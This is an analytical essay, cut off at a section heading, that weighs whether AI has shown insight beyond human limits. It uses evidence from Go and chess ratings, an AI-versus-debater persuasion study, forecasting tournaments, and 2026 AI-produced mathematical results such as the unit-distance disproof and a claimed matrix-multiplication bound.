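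A chess player rated *d* Elo points below an opponent should average 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. The best humans are rated a little over 2,800, and the best programs are rated above 3,600 on lists kept by computer-chess enthusiasts. With a gap of 800, a person would score about one point in 100 games. The gap is only approximate, because the programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

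Go shows an even larger gap. The version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 had a rating of 3,739 on DeepMind's own scale. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing itself, reached 5,185. With that difference in ratings, the version that beat Lee would win, on average, about one game in 4,000 against AlphaGo Zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception that speed explains, so these gaps don't refute them. AlphaGo Zero can be used to test that explanation, because its developers could switch off the search and have the network choose each move without looking ahead. Its rating then fell to 3,055, still close to the 3,144 of the earlier version that had beaten the European champion 5–0. So the network could judge positions about as well as a professional player, but it needed fast search to become superhuman.

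AlphaGo Zero's sample efficiency was also very low. It developed its judgement by playing about 29 million games against itself, whereas a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee is the usual example of machine insight. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players conventionally thought it would give away too much territory. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The program had estimated the chance that a human would play there at about one in 10,000.

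AlphaGo had learned from human games that people almost never play the move, so it can't have simply copied it. It chose the move anyway because of search and practice against itself. The move may not show insight, though, because a player can find one excellent move by looking further ahead. Better evidence of insight is that professionals' own play improved after they began studying with such programs, and that grandmasters have learned concepts from a chess program. People can't copy the machines' speed, so some of what the machines found must have been ideas.

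People had studied Go for more than two thousand years but were still far from the best possible play. Long effort by experts is therefore weak evidence that they have little room left to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that Go, unlike most real tasks, has exact rules and allows unlimited practice.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. It included four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about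 something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in major international contests; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
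| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment, while the other rows pool all three experiments. The debaters had chosen the policy proposals themselves, and in most groups the four best persuaders won prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

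The researchers then tested whether speed explained the AI's lead. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

This is good evidence that the lead came from speed and volume, not from deeper insight into what changes people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues think the important quantity is the number of checkable factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, this number closely tracked how persuasive each group was. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, so better knowledge of the facts does not adequately explain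 the lead either.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and only tied with them, so each of the debaters' claims apparently had more effect. But the AI matched them without weeks of notice or paid research. Its broad knowledge may have replaced their preparation, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of knowledge and preparation.

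In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* goes too far when it lists the prediction about persuasion, along with the one about forecasting, among those that are already false or soon will be. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and people can agree with a policy without doing that. They had already criticised an earlier test that asked people to give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. The donation experiment asked for only £1, which makes it an even weaker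 test, so their prediction is still untested.

Their broader claim, that people are already near the limit of persuasion, looks wrong for typed conversations between strangers, where the AI moved opinions by about 13 points and elite debaters moved them by about 8. Most of that difference came from speed, the limitation they thought would be irrelevant in most areas.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The AI's advantage might be smaller in speech, where it can't send 294 words at once, or against a friend the listener already trusts.

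### Forecasting

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. That summer's questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship and how much oil would cost. Other AIs came second and fifth, and the best humans came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times article gives the places but not the points, so it doesn't show how close the contest was. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning program, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

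The Cup rewards effort as well as judgement. Forecasters earn the most points by being closest to the right answer for the longest time, which favours a program that can answer every question and update its forecasts constantly. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd in a field of 1,130 people in the spring Cup. It also placed 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, a much less impressive result.

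A stricter comparison puts ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters, or Pros, against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score per question in each contest so far. Zero would be a tie, and negative scores mean the Pros won.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
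| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is effectively a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 94% of the time. The four best individual forecasters were all Pros, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not make up for weaker ones, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

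A separate test, ForecastBench, gave a similar result in July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about unusual events. But the institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so it had to estimate how well they would have done on newer questions.

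The first prediction has therefore held so far. By December 2026 AI had matched the best human forecasters but had not clearly outperformed a trained team. But these contests include many questions outside geopolitics, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, so they don't test exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

A tie between the bots and the Pros doesn't show that chance sets the limit at that level, because bots would also pass through it on their way to a much higher one. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could overtake the Pros by mid-2027. If the bots pull clearly ahead, the Pros can't have been at the ceiling, but if they stay level for several years despite better models, the ceiling view will look much stronger. Finding out would take large contests. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros answered only 99 of the spring questions, too few to distinguish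 two forecasters whose estimates differ as little as 60% and 70%.

How the bots caught up is also uncertain. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says he thinks AI generally has worse judgement than people but makes up for it by doing far more research. He knows the system well but has a reason to praise it. He says a model can do work in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. His account suggests that people fall short of the limit partly because they run out of time, so some of their error is avoidable.

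None of these contests gave people and bots the same documents and amount of time, so they can't separate judgement from effort as the limits on the persuasive AI did. Skill at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, might be a better sign of insight. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told the blog that they still expected top superforecasters to do better.

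### When the human has an AI too

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI can't be more intelligent than people acting with its help is much harder to test than their predictions, because a person can always copy the AI's answer. An amateur who plays a chess program's moves will beat the world's best player, and a debater who could paste in an AI's messages would be exactly as persuasive as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to prevent this.

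The claim makes sense as an argument about power, Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern, because whoever controls a system can use its abilities. It doesn't show that human thinking is near a ceiling, since in these cases the machine does the thinking. They mostly avoid this problem in their prediction about forecasting by mentioning only "simple automated tools". But human forecasters already use AI for research, and one at the British company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's AI like another professional forecaster. If people who work this way keep up with the bots, it will be hard to tell how much of their success comes from human judgement.

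## Do the mathematical results of 2026 show insight?

Mathematics is the clearest place to look for insight in a machine, because it needs no laboratory and a trained reader can check a proof line by line. From May 2026 on, AI models produced proofs, or claimed proofs, for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Solving such a problem doesn't by itself show insight, because the model may have remembered the key step from something it read, or tried so many steps that one worked.

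### Telling insight from recall and search

Five kinds of evidence would help:

- *The idea is missing from the literature.* A model can't look up what nobody has written down. In First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, ten researchers each supplied a question that they had solved but not yet published, as Nature reported. The answer to a famous open problem is new by definition, but its main idea may be sitting in a paper about something else.
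- *The tools come from a distant field.* Somebody had to notice that they apply.
- *Somebody counted the failures.* A proof found on the first attempt is more impressive than one found on the ten-thousandth.
- *Earlier models failed at the same problem,* preferably with more computing time than the successful one had.
- *The idea works elsewhere.* A lucky trick usually solves one problem, while a better way of seeing things tends to solve several.

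Each has a weakness. For example, a model that has read about every field may not find any field distant, so a connection between fields that would take a person great imagination might take the model very little.

### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because each inner point has four neighbours and every pair involves two points.

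Erdős saw that a grid has more pairs of points at unit distance if you choose a longer distance as the unit. In a grid with spacing 1, each inner point has 12 others at distance exactly 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If the grid is shrunk to a fifth of its size, these distances become 1, which makes about 6*n* pairs. At distance √1105, each inner point has 32 others, which makes about 16*n* pairs, because 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 is a sum of two squares in several ways.

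With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a constant. As *n* grows, the exponent slowly falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could stop the exponent from falling towards 1. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is *n* to the power 4/3.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, checked the proof and published a simpler version. They show that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n* to the power 1 + ε unit distances.

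The improvement is tiny in practice. In the example the mathematicians worked out, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor reached 2. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, soon found a better version. ScienceAlert reports that it starts to beat the grid at around 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ points. Either version still refutes Erdős's conjecture, which ruled out every positive ε.

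### How the construction works

The point (*a*, *b*) corresponds to the complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart when the difference between their complex numbers has absolute value 1. Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers for which *a* and *b* are whole numbers, called the Gaussian integers.

Useful differences come from primes that factor in this larger number system. The number 5 is prime among ordinary whole numbers, but among the Gaussian integers it splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing one factor by the other gives

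(2 + *i*) ÷ (2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*) ÷ 5

which has absolute value exactly 1. Each further prime that splits, such as 13 or 17, offers another choice between two factors, so *s* such primes supply roughly 2ˢ unit steps. But larger primes bring larger denominators, which require a finer grid and therefore more points. That cost almost cancels the gain, which is why Erdős's exponent creeps back to 1.

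OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A *number field* adds solutions of equations, such as *i* or √5, to the ordinary fractions, and its *degree* measures how large the extension is. In some fields of high degree, a single ordinary prime splits into many factors. The simplified proof uses only the prime 101, which splits into *f* pairs of factors in a field of degree 2*f*. Increasing *f* therefore gives more choices from the same prime.

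The whole numbers of such a field form a lattice with *f* complex coordinates. Keeping one coordinate and discarding the others projects the lattice onto a flat sheet, as what Scientific American calls a "shadow". This would normally change the distances. The proof avoids this by using *CM fields*, in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them, so a unit step in the lattice is still a unit step in the shadow.

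Both the points and the unit distances now multiply as *f* grows. If there are at most *B*ᶠ points and at least *A*ᶠ pairs, with *A* larger than *B*, then

number of pairs ≥ (number of points)^(log *A* ÷ log *B*)

With *B* = 100 and *A* = 110, for example, the exponent is about 1.02, and it stays there however large *f* becomes.

It is hard to keep *A* above *B*, because fields of higher degree usually also have a larger *discriminant* and *class number*. These two numbers measure how complicated a field is, and their growth can easily cancel the gain. The proof needs an infinite tower of fields in which both numbers grow slowly enough. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such towers exist.

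So most of the parts had already been published. Others had used such towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, and the argument that produces many unit steps resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for another purpose. Alon and colleagues identify the new ingredient as letting the degree of the field grow without limit, and they cite two earlier papers that counted such unit steps in a fixed field. The disproof therefore clearly passes the test of using distant tools, but only partly the test of having a new idea.

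### Why people missed it

In comments published with the proof, Sawin explains why the idea looked hopeless. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed field. Every choice gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so the choice doesn't seem to matter. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree and failed. He had thought of raising the degree, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

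According to Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, a good mathematician had to do four things to find a counterexample. They had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough about towers of fields. If one expert in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks she and her co-authors would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier to look for one, but nobody had a reason to.

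The eighty years without a solution are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Many people failed to prove the conjecture, but few seriously tried to refute it, and hardly any of those tried this approach.

The model spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample. Arul Shankar, who read the record, says it went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. At one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Shankar concludes that such models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them out. The model produced the mathematical argument in one attempt, and people then used another AI tool to write it up more clearly.

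### Gowers's hints and Litt's low-hanging fruit

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who studies automated theorem proving, suggests measuring how hard a proof is by how many hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t* to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + *t*

The first term is included because anyone who lacks a *k*-bit hint can try all 2ᵏ possibilities instead. A 10-bit hint replaces about a thousand attempts and a 40-bit hint about a trillion. This puts insight and search on one scale, because a mind can find the right hint either by having the judgement to try the promising ones first or by being fast enough to try more of them.

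It seems that an expert would have needed few hints to find the unit-distance proof. The first would be to look for a counterexample, which is formally one bit, although Gowers counts it as more because hardly anyone thought the conjecture false. The second, a very general one, would be to build on the known construction. Sawin suggested a third, which is to use fields of increasing degree but keep the primes small. Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed many more hints to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem, the number of *different* distances among *n* points, because it used several ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

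Gowers at first misheard the news and thought that the model had *proved* Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample instead. A proof would have required a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He doesn't claim that this is what happened. He would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and he expects AI to produce results soon that will be harder to explain away.

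Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, calls it clever and natural, and says it is the first result an AI has produced autonomously that he finds exciting in itself. He compares it with a few other well-known problems that had short, clever solutions, such as the sensitivity conjecture in computer science. He suggests that specialists may overlook such solutions because they share a mistaken belief about the answer or don't know the field that contains the right tools. He thinks most famous problems in his own area need new theory instead.

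### Other models find the idea

If the proof needs few hints, other good models should be able to find it too. After OpenAI's announcement, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. The software let the model explore in rounds and carried partial results and failed attempts into the next round. After 15 rounds it had a 22-page draft that used the same central idea. But the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, and even a slight nudge in that direction would have given the model Gowers's first hint.

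Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that a November paper in the journal *PNAS* describes GPT-5.5 Pro reproducing the disproof on its own "in eight attempts", which could mean eight successes or one success on the eighth try. Mathematicians were already using GPT-5.5 Pro when the proof appeared in May, so the model probably hadn't seen it in training. If a commercially available model could find the argument, OpenAI's internal model didn't need unique abilities to find it.

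The idea also inspired people to disprove the *sum-product conjecture* for real numbers. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if you count the different sums and the different products of pairs from a large set of *n* numbers (a number can be paired with itself), at least one of the two counts must be close to *n*². For example, the numbers 1 to 10 produce only 19 sums but 42 products, while ten successive powers of 2 produce 19 products but 55 sums.

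In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) then gave this problem to an agent that planned, wrote and reviewed its proofs. The agent disproved the conjecture in seven of eight trials, and in the eighth it noticed a gap in its own argument. Some of its proofs resembled the existing ones, while others avoided an ingredient that the existing proofs relied on. Each trial used an average of 132,400 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 100,000 words, which is very little for a brute-force search.

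The original disproof is no longer in serious doubt. *Beyond the Library* (2026) translates it into 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The translation assumes two older theorems that the proof relies on, and their statements were compared by hand with the published sources.

### The quantum proof of August

At the start of August, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten more open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned games in which a referee sends a question to each of two players, who must answer without communicating. If their best strategy wins a single round 99% of the time, their chance of winning *n* rounds at once can be higher than 0.99ⁿ, because players who see all their questions together can coordinate their answers across rounds.

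Ran Raz proved long ago that the chance still falls exponentially for ordinary players. Quantum players share entangled particles, which lets them coordinate in ways ordinary players can't. The computer scientist Henry Yuen showed in 2016 that their chance falls at least as fast as some inverse power of *n*, but left open whether it falls exponentially. After 10,000 rounds, a chance that falls as 1/*n* is one in 10,000, whereas one that falls exponentially, as 0.99ⁿ, is less than one in 10⁴³.

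In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) says he was gratified that the model's proof begins where his paper ended and gets past the limits of his strategy. It uses techniques that he thinks specialists in operator theory probably know between them. In the reasoning that OpenAI released, the model states the problem, makes "a leap of intuition" to the right mathematical object, and then calculates that it works. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but he didn't yet know why anyone would have expected the approach to succeed or what else it could prove.

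This is closer to what people usually mean by insight than the unit-distance disproof was. One of the people who knew the problem best had not found the step and couldn't easily explain it once he saw it. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier, and it didn't get far, though the attempt was informal.

A result in statistics allows a clearer comparison between models. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false alarms when researchers test thousands of hypotheses at once. Experts had long assumed, without proof, that it also works for a common type of correlated data. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*, Edgar Dobriban of the University of Pennsylvania found a counterexample with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, the share of false alarms reaches 0.104, above the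 intended limit of 0.1. GPT-5.5 had failed after about 20 hours with several agents.

That is what you'd expect if the newer model had better ideas, since the older one had at least 13 times as long. But this is only one problem, and the newer model may also have known more statistics. Dobriban said that the solution combined known methods in an unusual way and was "not especially surprising" in the end.

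### Navier–Stokes and the six-dimensional sphere

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can develop a *singularity*, a point where some quantity such as speed becomes infinite in a finite time. A simple example of such growth is a quantity *y* that starts at 1 and always grows at the rate *y*². At time *t* it equals 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In a real fluid, viscosity works against this kind of growth, and the problem is whether it always prevents a singularity.

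On 8 September, OpenAI said that an internal model had proved that singularities can form. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort had begun only on 1 September. Kakaes writes in *Transformation*, a column for Quanta Magazine, that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents in the effort. *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, puts the time at 88 hours.

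If every agent ran the whole time, the total was 880,000 hours, or about a century of uninterrupted work. In Gowers's terms, 10,000 agents can test every possible 13-bit hint at once, since 2¹³ = 8,192. A search that large could replace a fair amount of insight, but not a 40-bit hint.

The dispute over credit affects the evidence of insight more than the number of agents does. Axios describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for work they haven't published. Kakaes adds that a long human research programme made the result possible. If the decisive idea came from other people's work, the proof could be correct and still show little insight by the model. Finding out would require a record of what the agents had access to, because a search of the published literature would miss unpublished work.

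A less famous result from the same weeks may be better evidence of insight. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a *complex structure*, meaning that you can cover them with smoothly fitting patches, each described by complex numbers. By 1951 mathematicians had settled every case except the six-dimensional sphere. On 23 August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that this sphere does have a complex structure, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude.

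An influential 1996 paper had asserted that no such structure exists, so recalling the literature would have suggested the wrong answer. Phillip Engel, a mathematician at the University of Illinois Chicago, has done the computations needed to convince himself that the result is true, and Boris Alexeev of OpenAI has formally proved a version of the statement. Experts are still working out how Alpöge's argument relates to that formal proof. It's also unclear how much of the idea came from Alpöge and how much from Claude.

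### Four thousand problems

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. 量子位 connects some of them with three more Millennium problems. The release contained 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems, or about one family for every eleven problems, although a family may contain several results and may only partly answer its problem.

This figure gives a rough count of the failures, which the earlier announcements lacked. It also confirms Litt's point in May that the best autonomous results came from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a human mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*, OpenAI calls the collection "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers" and warns that some of the results may have problems.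 So fewer than the 372 claimed results may survive checking.

### The permanent and VP ≠ VNP

Two of the year's results concern the *permanent*, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The *determinant*, *ad* − *bc*, differs only in its minus sign, but that makes it much easier to calculate for large grids. For a 100 × 100 grid, the usual method needs about a million steps for the determinant, while the best general method for the permanent needs about 10³².

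In the 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no shortcut for computing the permanent. Roughly, VP is the class of formulas that can be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a class that contains VP and in which the permanent is among the hardest formulas. Valiant's conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, means that the permanent lies outside VP, so the number of steps needed to compute it eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. It is the algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

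One of OpenAI's ten August results was a proof that computing the permanent takes at least about *n*² log log *n* steps. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that this result excited him more than any of the others. For a 100 × 100 grid, the formula gives about 15,000 steps, ignoring constants. That is only slightly above the obvious minimum of 10,000, one for each entry, and far below 10³².

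Two commenters on his post were unimpressed. One argued that the proof merely applies a method that Walter Baur and Volker Strassen published in the 1980s, and could have been a good student project. The other conceded that applying the method to the permanent took real work, but pointed out that the same argument gives similar bounds for formulas that are easy to compute, so it can't show what makes the permanent hard. Aaronson asked why, if the proof was so easy, the bound had stayed at *n*² for decades while a well-known research programme concentrated on the permanent. The first commenter replied that the programme had studied a related but different quantity.

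Both sides could be right. A result can stay unproved for decades, even though a known method would easily prove it, because nobody tries, as happened with the unit-distance problem. If both sides are right, the August bound shows thoroughness more than insight.

The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP that appeared in November are far more ambitious. A successful proof has to use some property of the permanent that no easily computed formula shares, and the August argument lacked one. If either proof holds up, that property will be the idea to examine, and finding it would probably take a much longer list of hints than anything in the unit-distance disproof. Until specialists have identified the property and checked that it does what the proof needs, it is better to treat both as claims than as proofs.

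### Is the matrix multiplication exponent 9/4?

Multiplying two *n* × *n* grids of numbers, or *matrices*, takes *n*³ multiplications by the textbook method. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Cutting a large matrix into quarters, then cutting those into quarters, and so on, repeats the saving at every level, so the total grows like *n* to the power log₂7, or about 2.81. Later methods brought the exponent down to about 2.37. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Many researchers thought it might get as close to 2 as you like.

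On 24 November OpenAI published a paper by an unnamed internal model that claims the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports the paper's claim that any method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free.

| Size *n* | Entries in the answer | Claimed minimum | Textbook method |
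|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 100 | 10,000 | About 15,800 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 500 million | 1 trillion |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | About 16 trillion | 10¹⁸ |

The claimed minimum says nothing new about small matrices, but pulls steadily away from *n*² as they grow. It won't make any computer faster.

*OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, by Kasanmascheff, reports that OpenAI had published a matching upper bound in October, with methods that get as close to 9/4 as you like for complex numbers. It also mentions a separate proof for every other number system. NDTV instead gives October's best bound as 2.371177, which would leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds.

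The November proof works by contradiction, and begins with a task that seems to have nothing to do with matrices, checking whether a list contains any repeated items. One way to do this is to build a network that sorts the list and compares neighbours. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that somebody could multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4.
2. The same shortcut would supply identities for compressing the networks for many separate lists into one much smaller network.
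3. Another theorem sets a minimum size for any network that does this checking.
4. The compressed network would be smaller than that minimum, which is impossible, so the supposed shortcut can't exist.

If checking 100 lists requires at least 5,000 parts and the shortcut would do it with 3,000 (both numbers are made up), then the shortcut cannot exist. Linking the two tasks would need a long hint, because lists don't appear in the question about matrices. The minimum in step 3 may itself be an important discovery that OpenAI failed to notice, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

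OpenAI also published a Lean version, but it covers only methods that don't use division, while the paper's claim also allows division. This gap is probably less serious than it sounds, because Strassen proved in 1973 that over infinite number systems, such as the real numbers, division doesn't reduce the number of multiplications needed for tasks like matrix multiplication. Lean also checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so specialists still have to confirm that this statement matches the standard definition of the matrix multiplication exponent. No independent review of the lower bound had appeared when the paper came out.

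The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2. If he and OpenAI mean the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong. The Lean check supports OpenAI's answer to the extent that the formal statement it checked matches the intended claim.

Kasanmascheff reports that on 25 November Aaronson singled out this lower bound and another that OpenAI claimed for the Fourier transform, a method of splitting a signal into its frequencies. The prospect of proving *any* exponent above 2 surprised him most. His reaction counts for more than general amazement because he works in the field.

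The bound also seems to belong to a larger framework. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* mentions a companion paper that supplies the geometry behind the bound. That paper extends the *asymptotic spectrum of tensors*, a theory that Strassen began in the 1980s for comparing how much computation tasks such as matrix multiplication need when you do very many of them together. If other researchers can use the new geometry to prove further bounds, that will be better evidence of insight than the 9/4 bound itself.

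### Selection, search and old tools

A sceptic can explain much of this record without crediting the models with deep insight. The companies choose which successes to announce. OpenAI said that for some of its answers to the First Proof test in February, people had picked the best of a few attempts. Wood warns that the unit-distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

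Selection exaggerates how reliable the models are and how hard the typical problem was, but it can't produce a correct proof. A person or a model still has to find each argument that survives checking. Guessing the answers to 4,000 true-or-false questions will get about 2,000 right, but 4,000 random attempts at a twenty-page proof will produce no correct proofs.

The possibility that the results came from large searches is harder to dismiss, particularly for Navier–Stokes, but it fits the other results less well. Huang's agent needed only about as much reasoning as would fill a novel, and GPT-5.6 succeeded in much less time than GPT-5.5 had spent failing. Every mathematician also searches, by trying ideas that don't work. Those with more insight have to try fewer of them, and by that standard the newer models have improved.

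The sceptic can also point out that the models mostly recombine known tools. Melissa Lee, a mathematician, wrote in ScienceAlert that breakthroughs need expertise, sustained effort and occasional conceptual leaps, and that it was still unclear whether AI could make those leaps. Her article appeared in May, before the quantum proof and the claims of the autumn. A great deal of admired human work also recombines known tools, as when a mathematician solves a geometry problem with someone else's number theory. Only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations are useful, and choosing well among them is a large part of having good ideas.

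In December 2025, Terence Tao offered a subtler version of this doubt by distinguishing *cleverness* from intelligence. A clever system can solve many kinds of hard problem by improvised means, which may include luck, brute force or tricks from its training data. In people, cleverness and intelligence tend to go together, but Tao thought that AI can be clever without being intelligent. He compared the result to a magic trick, which can seem less impressive once you learn how it is done. Tao has since joined other Fields medallists in an open letter criticising AI companies for treating mathematical problems as benchmarks.

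The comparison suits the unit-distance disproof quite well. Bloom says he was less surprised once he learned the result was a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw it generalised Erdős's own construction. But people often feel this way about human proofs too, and Tsimerman warns that it's always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Using fields of growing degree made the unit-distance problem much easier, so the idea still counts as insight, even if the model reached it by cleverness in Tao's sense.

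Tao's distinction matters more after a proof is found. Someone who understands why a trick worked can say where else it should apply, and so is better prepared for the next problem than someone who only found a trick that worked once. People applied the unit-distance idea to the sum-product conjecture in this way. Yuen spent about an hour asking ChatGPT what else the techniques in the quantum proof could show, and came away frustrated.

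## Can AI form a new theory rather than solve a set problem?

People had already posed almost every problem that AI models solved in 2026. Erdős, for example, had asked about unit distances, and Hopf about spheres. Scientists sometimes first have to invent the concepts that let them ask a better question. Einstein did this for special relativity, even though another physicist already had the equations.

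### Lorentz had the equations

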